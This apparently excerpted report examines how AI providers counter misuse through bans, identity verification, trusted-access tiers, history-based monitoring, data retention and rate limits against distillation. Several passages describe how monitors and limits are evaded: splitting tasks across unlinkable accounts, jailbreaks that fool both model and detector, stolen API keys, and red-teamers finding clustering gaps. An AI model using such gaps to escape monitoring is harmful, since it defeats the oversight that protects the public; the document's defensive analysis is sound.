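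The 35% figure is not an estimate of how many suspensions are wrong, because people who appeal to an outside body are more likely than others to have a good case. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them directly, though these included removals of individual posts as well as suspensions. Both figures suggest that a real review changes many outcomes. Outside review of AI bans would be harder, because the evidence would often be a private conversation.

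A ban can severely harm people who depend on their account. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta says older tools were responsible for the bans in the *New York Times* investigation on which the article is based. It also says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, but did not say how many mistakes they still make.

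Hackers took over accounts that another woman in the article, Athenia Rodney, used for running a community group. Meta then deleted the accounts for alleged child exploitation material, and her identity documents and complaints had no effect until the newspaper intervened. The owner of a stolen API key could likewise be blamed for what a thief did with their account.

A ban can harm an innocent user far more than the people it is meant to stop. An honest person typically has one identity, one workplace and one payment card, and would not buy an account in someone else's name, while a reseller may have hundreds of accounts ready. A wrongly banned Claude user can appeal and still export their data, which limits the damage.

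Companies can reduce this imbalance by checking a user's identity before banning them. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity and ban the account only if they fail. This gives honest users a chance to keep their accounts, while a reseller has to find a convincing identity for each account.

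## Checking who users are before giving access

Anthropic's pre-ban identity check happens only after an account looks suspicious. Some companies now also run *trusted access* programs, which verify users before giving them capabilities that ordinary accounts lack.

Opening an ordinary account is cheap, since a US phone verification costs 26 cents on average. A credible identity is much harder to replace. Most people have one face and one legal name, so someone who loses a verified account can't return with just a new email address.

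A professional record takes even longer to build, usually longer than spammers took to replace a payment account. Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. To qualify for the middle tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

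Identity checks are much harder to pass for someone who has to build an identity from nothing than for someone who steals one, borrows one or already has one.

### When companies ask for proof

The least intrusive approach is to ask for identification only when something looks wrong, as Anthropic does when it sees signs of resale. Few honest users have to show a passport, but an attacker whose activity looks ordinary avoids the check. A blocked request can also lead to verification. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example in which the user gets a warning and a link to apply for verified access.

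A company can instead check everyone who wants a particular capability. In 2025 OpenAI announced that organizations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models through its API. Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, expected developers to need photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organization. Checking everyone covers attackers who give no outward sign of their intent, but it inconveniences everyone else. OpenAI's requirement also left a gap because it verified organizations rather than each of their users, according to Litan, an analyst who spoke to IT Brew (2025).

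*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions do much of the vetting of people who want to use biological AI tools. The proposal borrows from the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who their customers are. A researcher would apply through a university, hospital or company, which would confirm their identity, role and purpose. The tool's provider would decide which institutions to trust and demand more of them for riskier tools. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its staff.

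Knowing a user's purpose also makes later monitoring more informative. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a vaccine researcher whose designs resemble influenza proteins. A reviewer could see that the designs fit the stated purpose and let the work continue. The same designs from someone who claimed to be analyzing mitochondrial genomes would be a reason to investigate.

### OpenAI's program for cyber defenders

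OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and has since renamed it Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the pilot aimed to reduce friction for defenders while preventing malicious activity.

Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check, which OpenAI conducts through the company Persona, covers a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the user's device. Organizations may have to describe their security work and provide evidence that OpenAI can trust them.

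OpenAI offers two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, such as analyzing malware or checking that a vulnerability fix works. Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for, adds specialized models for penetration testing and advanced vulnerability research.

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a company test of how often models completed requests involving advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. An impostor who got into Blue would therefore gain almost no help with these tasks, while one who got into Red would gain a great deal.

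OpenAI still monitors what approved users do, limits them to systems they own or have permission to test, and forbids them from passing their access on. It also says its safeguards continue to block malicious activity such as stealing passwords and deploying malware.

An ID check establishes who applied for access, but not who is logging in months later. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey, which is a login secret stored on a physical device. It is much harder to copy or steal through a fake login page than a password. OpenAI announced that the rule would begin on September 1, 2026, but now gives existing members until October 1. Members who don't comply return to ordinary access. Organizations go through a separate process.

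### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| What it unlocks | Work such as malware analysis and responding to attacks | Authorized penetration testing and development of attack tools | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
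| Main evidence | Photo ID, a description of the work and, for organizations, business details | Also an established testing team or firm, and staff background checks | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

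Applicants may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester faces the same biology restrictions as anyone else. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. This requirement matters because the customers of the banned life-sciences platform kept reaching Claude through companies whose conversations Anthropic did not retain.

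A firm that wants to use its access on behalf of clients needs separate approval, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves. The rule is meant to keep verified customers from reselling access.

### Access for biologists

Only organizations, not individuals, can join OpenAI's biology program. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organization to show that it exists, that the applicant is authorized to act for it, and that the proposed research fits its mission. Approved organizations can use OpenAI's mainline models for work such as developing vaccines and diagnostics, but they must apply separately to use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model.

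The terms also deal with misuse by an organization's own staff. They cover channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization and monitors for abuse.

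In August 2026 Anthropic promised trusted access for professional biologists, who still could not rely on Fable 5 for their research.

### Why knowing the user helps

In Wybitul's 2025 proposal, a classifier first flags answers that belong to a risk category, such as advanced virology. The system then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Everyday questions would need no verification, and the model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

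Wybitul suggests starting with a single high-risk category covering advanced biology, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity. Users would need an email address from an institution and confirmation from one of its authorized representatives. If the classifier's result for an answer was uncertain, the model would continue and the system would log the exchange for review.

Verification can stop most attackers while shutting out far fewer legitimate users than blocking everyone would. Suppose 10,000 people want a capability and 10 of them are attackers. Blocking everyone stops all 10 but also shuts out 9,990 legitimate users. If verification instead rejects 9 of the attackers and 5% of the legitimate users, only about 500 legitimate users lose access, and Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio rises from 1 to 18. But the remaining attacker gets a model that refuses much less, so these programs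 keep monitoring people after approving them.

Anthropic's biological cases also support checking users and their institutions. The company says sophisticated users exploit biology's dual-use nature to maintain "plausible deniability" (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). The National (2026) reports that institutional affiliation helped raise the company's suspicions about the chikungunya project.

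But the researchers' affiliation did not prove what they intended. Anthropic withheld their names partly because it was uncertain of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Knowing where someone works can still justify denying them a dangerous capability, because that decision requires much less certainty than accusing them of building a weapon.

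### Stolen and lent access

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse." One reason is that a verified account is especially valuable to a thief, who gets fewer refusals and the benefit of someone else's good reputation.

Hardware passkeys protect a person's login, but software often connects to a model with an API key. Anthropic requires Defense Access organizations to replace these keys at least every seven days and will ban long-lived keys from December 15, 2026. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have cut them off much sooner. The limit would help less if an intruder were still inside the customer's systems when the key changed.

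OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the stronger login protections on an account. This makes it harder for a thief to get in by persuading staff, but it also means that a member who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

A passkey can't stop its owner from deliberately letting someone else use the account, so companies rely on contracts and monitoring. OpenAI's biology terms, for example, require most customers to cover claims from third parties harmed by prohibited use. That gives a university or drug company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but an organization that exists only to get access would have little to lose.

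### Attackers with genuine credentials

Verification works best against people who lie about who they are. Anthropic describes a user who posed as a US defense manufacturer while drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defense company. Checking the firm's business registration and the user's authority to represent it would probably have exposed the lie.

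Checking credentials works less well when a criminal's credentials are real. Many companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. Anthropic says that one of the attackers it linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Anthropic's program is open to bug bounty hunters and lets them cite their bounty profiles, so a criminal could use a real bounty record to appear honest. They would still have to give Anthropic their real name or a convincing false one, and the risk of being identified may deter many criminals who are otherwise qualified.

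Insiders are harder to deal with because they have already passed the checks. Feldman and colleagues warn that a researcher could do legitimate work while slowly gathering knowledge for a harmful purpose, and say that no access control fully solves this problem. Comparing a user's activity with their declared purpose may reveal a sudden change but is much less likely to reveal a gradual one.

State researchers pose a different problem. The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases worked at real institutions, some with advanced laboratories, and a passport check would only have confirmed that. A state can also create front institutions. Feldman and colleagues concede that their system cannot reliably keep these out, though they note that banks have ways of detecting actors who hide behind complex ownership. Even when a user's documents are genuine, the provider still has to decide which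 institutions and governments it trusts.

### Privacy

Verification requires people to hand over sensitive information even if they have done nothing wrong. An applicant may have to provide a passport and a selfie, then let the AI company keep conversations that reveal weaknesses in their employer's systems. A breach could expose all of this, including facial data, which is much harder to replace than a stolen password.

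Wybitul accepts that privacy concerns are unavoidable, but would limit them by requiring verification only for high-risk subjects and leaving the checks to companies that already verify identities. An AI company would then have less reason to hold identity documents itself, although the company doing the checks would still have them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep their retained data in cloud storage they control. These measures would reduce the amount of data in any one place, but people who need anonymity would still have to choose between privacy and access.

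### Who gets left out

Independent researchers face the clearest disadvantage. They can apply for Daybreak Blue, but it does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They would need Daybreak Red for that, and only organizations can get it. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Claude Mythos 5.2 in Defense Access, so an approved individual can use it for defensive work.

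Feldman and colleagues argue that restricting advanced biological design tools to institutions has few downsides, because a design has almost no practical effect until someone tests it in a laboratory. People without an institution could ask one to sponsor them. The case for this restriction is much weaker in cybersecurity, where someone with a laptop can find and report an important flaw. Sponsorship also favors the well connected. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but it may only mean that nobody there knows the applicant.

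Location can exclude people regardless of their record. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Such rules are a crude but workable way to block state researchers with genuine credentials. They also shut out honest defenders in the same countries, who have no way to qualify.

Companies have tried to reduce some of these barriers. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offers subsidized access to nonprofits, critical infrastructure organizations and people who maintain open-source software, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

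Approval can be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. Red Team applicants currently wait more than two weeks, though those who qualify for Defense Access can use it in the meantime. The companies' program pages do not give rejection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often legitimate applicants are rejected.

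### Companies as judges of legitimacy

Trusted access gives AI companies a lot of power over other people's work. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, though rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI once removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process. It apologized, but they had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

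OpenAI says it does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It aims to use objective criteria and to automate decisions over time. Clear criteria would limit favoritism and let applicants see what they need to qualify, but the company would still choose the criteria. For example, a rule that only organizations may use a model is objective, but it excludes every independent researcher.

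Governments could take over some decisions about access, and Anthropic already reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Officials may know more than an AI company does about threats to critical infrastructure. But a power company in another country might not want the US government to help decide whether it can test its own grid.

Feldman and colleagues also propose that providers share lists of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse. Otherwise, someone banned by one provider can go straight to the next. With a shared list, losing a verified identity would have far more serious consequences, but one company's mistake could shut an innocent researcher out of every major tool. They leave appeals to each provider, but a shared list would need a way to correct a mistake everywhere at once.

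## Judging many requests together

The monitoring that follows an identity check can also cover ordinary accounts. It evaluates many requests together, over days or weeks, instead of one at a time.

### Many requests, many chances to notice

The main argument for monitoring is that serious misuse usually takes a lot of help. A small group with little training that wanted to make a biological weapon would keep getting stuck, and would probably need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers from a model. The provider needs to notice only one of the group's requests to ban the users and alert the police, so a detector can miss most harmful requests and still catch nearly everyone who makes them.

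If a detector has a chance p of noticing each harmful request, and the attacker needs n requests, then:

Chance of noticing the attacker at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, a detector that flags only 3% of harmful requests has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of the 150 harmful requests an attacker needs to make. On average, it would first flag one after about 33 requests. A provider could have people review only the few requests that look most suspicious, because it wouldn't need to catch every harmful one.

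The argument depends on several assumptions, including that an attacker needs many answers. If 10 are enough, the same detector has only a 26% chance of catching the misuse. This assumption may become less reliable as models improve, because a model that surpasses human experts might do in a few answers what now takes hundreds.

The formula also treats each request as an independent chance to detect the attacker, but a jailbreak that fools both the model and the detector may work every time. If a fifth of attackers had a jailbreak that always worked, the provider would catch at most 80% of attackers, however many requests they made. Providers hope that attackers cannot develop such a jailbreak without getting banned while testing it.

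The number of attackers also matters. A safeguard that detects 99% of attackers will probably catch all five if five people try, but will miss about two if 200 try. A provider that discovers more than a few serious attempts would need to tighten its safeguards or withdraw the service.

The last two conditions are the hardest to meet. The provider has to know which requests come from the same person, and catching that person has to end the attempt.

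### From stored requests to an investigator

To monitor histories, a provider stores requests, groups those that may belong together, scores each one and escalates the worst groups. The simplest way to group requests is by account. A provider can also group accounts that share a payment card or network, or look for similar requests from different accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups requests by their content, built in response to cases where attackers had split one operation across many conversations. An ordinary detector first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then turns the request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from any user. When the scores of the most suspicious requests in a cluster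 add up to a high enough total, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. Few requests need that last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

A provider must then decide what to do about the user. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension. If the user continues, the provider warns them and then bans the account. A person reviews the most serious cases and reports them to the authorities. Limiting human review to these cases saves investigators' time, but many users would lose their accounts before anyone had looked at what they were doing.

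### Anthropic's risk score

Anthropic has published a method for scoring accounts involved in cyberattacks, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100 and has three components. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

| Component | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
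| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's malicious intent is, their technical skill, their attempts to avoid detection and other intelligence about them |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how easily the user could automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. ARiES adds them instead. If an account scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact because investigators have found no victim, its total is 60, whereas multiplying would give zero. Guru and colleagues want to notice people who have built working malware but not yet used it, as well as inexperienced users with no malicious intent who accidentally produce a dangerous tool.

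As a result, the score measures how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It is useful for deciding which cases investigators should read first, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans, because the inexperienced user probably needs a safeguard more than a punishment.

The number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (r = 0.27) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques. A group behind a 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score with 30, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out much of the attack without waiting for instructions. Accounts that used Claude inside networks they had already broken into also tended to score higher. A provider that only counted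 suspicious activities could therefore overlook some of its most dangerous users.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

All 832 accounts had already been banned, and Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail about what they had done. The study can therefore show how ARiES ranks known attackers, but not how well it would separate them from honest users. A professional penetration tester might use many of the same techniques, and a provider that monitors everyone sees far more honest users than attackers.

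### Why most alerts are false

Imagine a provider with a million users, of whom 100 are attackers. Its monitor flags 99% of the attackers and only 1% of the honest users. That sounds accurate, but it produces 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged user is an attacker:

P(attacker | flag) = P(flag | attacker) × P(attacker) / P(flag)

= (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999)

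≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

Catching the one remaining attacker would hardly change this result. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about one honest user in 10,000, a hundredth as many as it does now.

A second check that uses different evidence can remove most of the false alerts. If it is as accurate as the first, it will leave about 98 attackers and 100 honest users, so roughly half the remaining alerts will be correct. At ten minutes per case, an investigator would need about 1,700 hours to read all the original alerts, but only 33 to read those that remain.

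The benefit is much smaller if both checks respond to the same clue. A virologist whose vocabulary triggers the first check will probably trigger the second as well, and repeated alarming questions from that virologist are not independent evidence of guilt. A user's history is more useful when it contains another kind of evidence, such as work that does not fit the user's declared purpose.

Attackers are usually much more common in experiments than on a real service. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) concerns groups of accounts that work together to copy a model's abilities. Each test covered a week of activity from at most 364 accounts. In tests with 50 colluding accounts, those accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the total. Among 100,000 accounts on a real service, 50 would make up 0.05%. A detector that does well in such a test could still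 overwhelm investigators with false alerts on a real service.

### What a memory of past requests adds

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to remember a user's earlier requests when harmful biology and cybersecurity tasks are split into questions that look harmless individually. It used AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

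A standard classifier that judged these questions one at a time scored 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76. The researchers then gave the system a memory that held up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, drawn from a simulated history of 10 to 400 requests. A model judged the user from the requests in this memory.

Adding the request history raised a larger model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised that of the smaller, specially trained classifier only from 0.76 to 0.79. A longer history is apparently of limited use unless the model can infer what the requests could accomplish together. False positives also rose considerably when harmful requests were a small share of a user's activity.

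That system was designed for providers that could trace each request to one user. The 2026 monitor instead looked for related requests across accounts. The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among ordinary conversations and compared their monitor with one without memory.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
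| 10 | With memory | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Without memory | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | With memory | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.5% |

Memory helped in both settings, but both monitors caught fewer campaigns when harmful conversations were rarer. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of memory narrows as benign traffic grows very large. At the lowest error rate in the table, a service with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 15,000 of them. The percentage of campaigns caught is a lenient measure for both monitors, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses even one of its harmful requests.

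The monitor with memory also tended to catch attacks earlier. When there were 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, a stricter version caught 85% of campaigns while refusing 4.3% of benign conversations. A monitor without memory had to refuse 9% of them to catch as many campaigns.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the system, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that some related requests ended up in different clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The team changed the monitor to address both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people reused variations of the same attack under different accounts. But Brown and colleagues concluded that a determined attacker could still hide some of the evidence.

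### Why new identities have to cost something

Remembering past requests is useful only if the provider can connect them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that if a provider cannot tell which requests come from the same person, monitoring cannot both stop misuse and spare legitimate users.

The defense therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new identity. The argument from many requests gives the chance of catching someone at least once, but getting caught matters little to a person who can start again with a clean history by paying 26 cents for a US phone verification. Even if detection is 99% likely, it then causes only a small inconvenience. If returning instead requires a new legal name or another employer willing to vouch for the user, one detection may be enough to end the attempt.

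When identities are hard to obtain, account histories also become more informative, because someone with only one account will leave most of the evidence there. Monitoring should therefore work best for verified users, who can also do the most harm because their models refuse less. It will be weakest for free accounts, where a provider may need to rely more on classifiers that judge each request on its own.

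A monitor that judges requests together might link two harmless customers of a reseller and mistake their separate questions for a single plan. But an account's history can also help, because a sudden change in activity may reveal that someone has stolen its API key.

### Keeping conversations and protecting privacy

Looking for patterns over time requires keeping the conversations. This isn't possible under the zero-data-retention arrangements that hid part of the life-sciences platform's activity from Anthropic.

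Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some jailbreaks involve hundreds of slightly different requests, and espionage or extortion campaigns may be visible only when many requests are examined together. The rule mainly affected businesses, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

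By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations stored under this rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. That period covers the three weeks in which criminals used a stolen key, but a research project can last much longer.

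These limits matter because most alerts are likely to be false. In the example with a million users, reading every flagged conversation would expose the work of about 10,000 honest people to find 99 attackers. That work could include medical records or legal advice. Automated checks before human review would protect privacy and save time.

Many regulated businesses told Anthropic that they could not easily use a model under these terms. Some have rules about who may see confidential information, and adding a company that stores their data can mean notifying their own customers and changing contracts. In September 2026 Anthropic responded with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how businesses can keep the records in cloud storage they control while Anthropic's software looks for misuse. Alerts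 go to the business, whose staff can investigate.

This arrangement suits a bank whose key has been stolen, since the bank wants to find the thief and knows what its employees normally do. It is less reassuring when the customer is the one misusing the model, or when the person reading the alerts is involved. Anthropic still runs classifiers on every request and can act against accounts, but the customer does part of the investigation and may have a reason to ignore what it finds.

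The new system is arriving in phases. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this option if someone misuses it. Qualifying customers can still use older Claude models without retention, so the rule gives Anthropic no history of how they use those models.

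In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* introduced a different approach called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. Images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires OpenAI to report, are an exception.

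OpenAI therefore keeps more of the decision than it would if it relied on customers to investigate, but it has much less evidence to base it on. A label such as "cyber misuse, severe" could describe an attacker or a security team doing its job. Customers who want to appeal can share more information, and an innocent company has good reason to, although it may have to give up some of the privacy it was promised.

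Outsiders had little way to check these assurances when OpenAI announced the system, because the company had not yet published the technical details, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The rollout began on September 22, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. In both companies' systems, software still has to read the conversations, so customers are trusting the software and its security even if no employee reads them. Neither company explained in its announcement how it would connect suspicious activity at one customer with related activity at another.

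### Sharing signals between companies

An attacker who uses several models leaves part of the evidence with each provider, so companies can help each other with tips like the one WhatsApp gave OpenAI. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic regularly shares technical indicators, descriptions of attackers' methods and the results of investigations with partners in government and industry. OpenAI (2025) listed two industry groups among its collaborations: the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop advanced AI, and the Tech Coalition, which works against online child sexual abuse. Little public evidence shows how often AI companies exchange such information or how many attackers they catch because of it.

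If only 1% of a company's automated alerts are correct, sharing them all with other companies would mostly spread suspicion about innocent people. When two companies flag the same person, the evidence is much stronger, but only if neither was influenced by the other's alert. Companies can avoid much of this problem by sharing confirmed cases instead and saying how they confirmed them.

Technical indicators usually reveal less about customers than conversations do, but they go out of date when the attacker changes servers. A name or identity document stays useful longer, but sharing it carries the same risk to innocent people as the shared ban lists Feldman and colleagues propose. Stricter privacy protections leave less to share. If OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, it can tell another company little about the methods behind the alert unless the customer agrees to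 provide more.

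## Harms that need volume

A monitor that adds up evidence over many requests works best against misuse that takes many requests. Spam, mass fraud and the copying of AI models usually take many, because a single message or answer is worth very little. Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, estimated that in 2004 about 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale. At that rate, a spammer who wanted 100 sales had to send about 3.3 million emails.

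Someone breaking into a computer system can stop as soon as one attempt works. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They may have sent a model many requests in that time, but they did not have to keep sending them for weeks. A daily limit on requests might slow such an attack, but it cannot make it unprofitable.

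Volume is therefore hard to avoid only when the harm or profit builds up from many small gains. Even then, the volume an attacker needs can fall. Laurie and Clayton cite response rates of 0.7–1.6% for promotional emails that people had agreed to receive. Spam is unlikely to do that well, but if better writing raised its response rate from 0.003% to 0.03%, the same 100 sales would take about 330,000 emails.

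### Copying a model from its answers

*Distillation* means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers give a capable "teacher" model many questions or tasks, then train a smaller "student" model to imitate its answers. This is a standard way to make a cheaper version of one's own model. Anthropic objects when another company distills a model covertly, on a large scale and without permission.

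Copying a model through distillation takes far more requests than getting help with one project, because the copy must be trained on examples from many kinds of tasks. The most useful examples include the original model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to the copy, and that in its own research a distilled model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when few of the copied exchanges covered those subjects.

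Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba ran the largest campaign it has measured. It counted over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic says the answers helped train three versions of Alibaba's model, Qwen.

Anthropic gave an earlier count in a June 10 letter to US senators. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In February, Anthropic accused three other Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, Tom's Hardware reported.

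All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its model and has asked the US government to help. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

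### What a limit on each account can do

A *rate limit* caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. Whether it would stop a campaign depends on how many requests each account has to make. The averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of accounts and days.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
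| Zhipu | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, from the June letter | 28.8 million | 45 days | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

These rough figures assume that every account was active for the whole period. If some were banned and replaced, the others carried more. The Zhipu row also assumes that all the exchanges Anthropic counted in one part of the company's system went through the 273 accounts.

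At 860 exchanges a day, an account sends one about every 100 seconds, day and night. A person chatting wouldn't keep that up, but a business whose software uses Claude easily could. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up its peak rate, not many more than the 25,000 in the June letter. The Moonshot accounts averaged only six exchanges a day, so a cap low enough to restrict them would make Claude useless to almost everyone.

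A limit is more effective when the provider also bans accounts quickly, because the two together determine how much an attacker gets from each account:

Account cost per exchange = price of an account / (daily limit × days before a ban)

Suppose a working account costs $20 and makes 860 exchanges a day for 30 days, or 25,800 in total. An attacker who wanted 151 million exchanges would spend about $117,000 on accounts. Either a limit of 100 exchanges a day or a ban after three days would raise that to roughly $1 million. Using both would reduce each account to 300 exchanges and raise the total to about $10 million. Faster bans, if accurate, don't inconvenience honest customers the way a low limit does.

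A large technology company might still pay $10 million for a better model. It could also pay much less, because the networks behind these campaigns use stolen cards and API keys, according to Anthropic. Rate limits are more useful for forcing an attacker to use many accounts than for raising its costs. Each additional account gives investigators another chance to link them.

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second. Even if the switch had stopped the campaign for a whole day at its peak, Alibaba would have lost only about 3 million exchanges, or 2% of the total Anthropic counted. Anthropic also found that distillation could greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered, so even a ban that cut a campaign in half might have come too late.

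### Copying from real users' conversations

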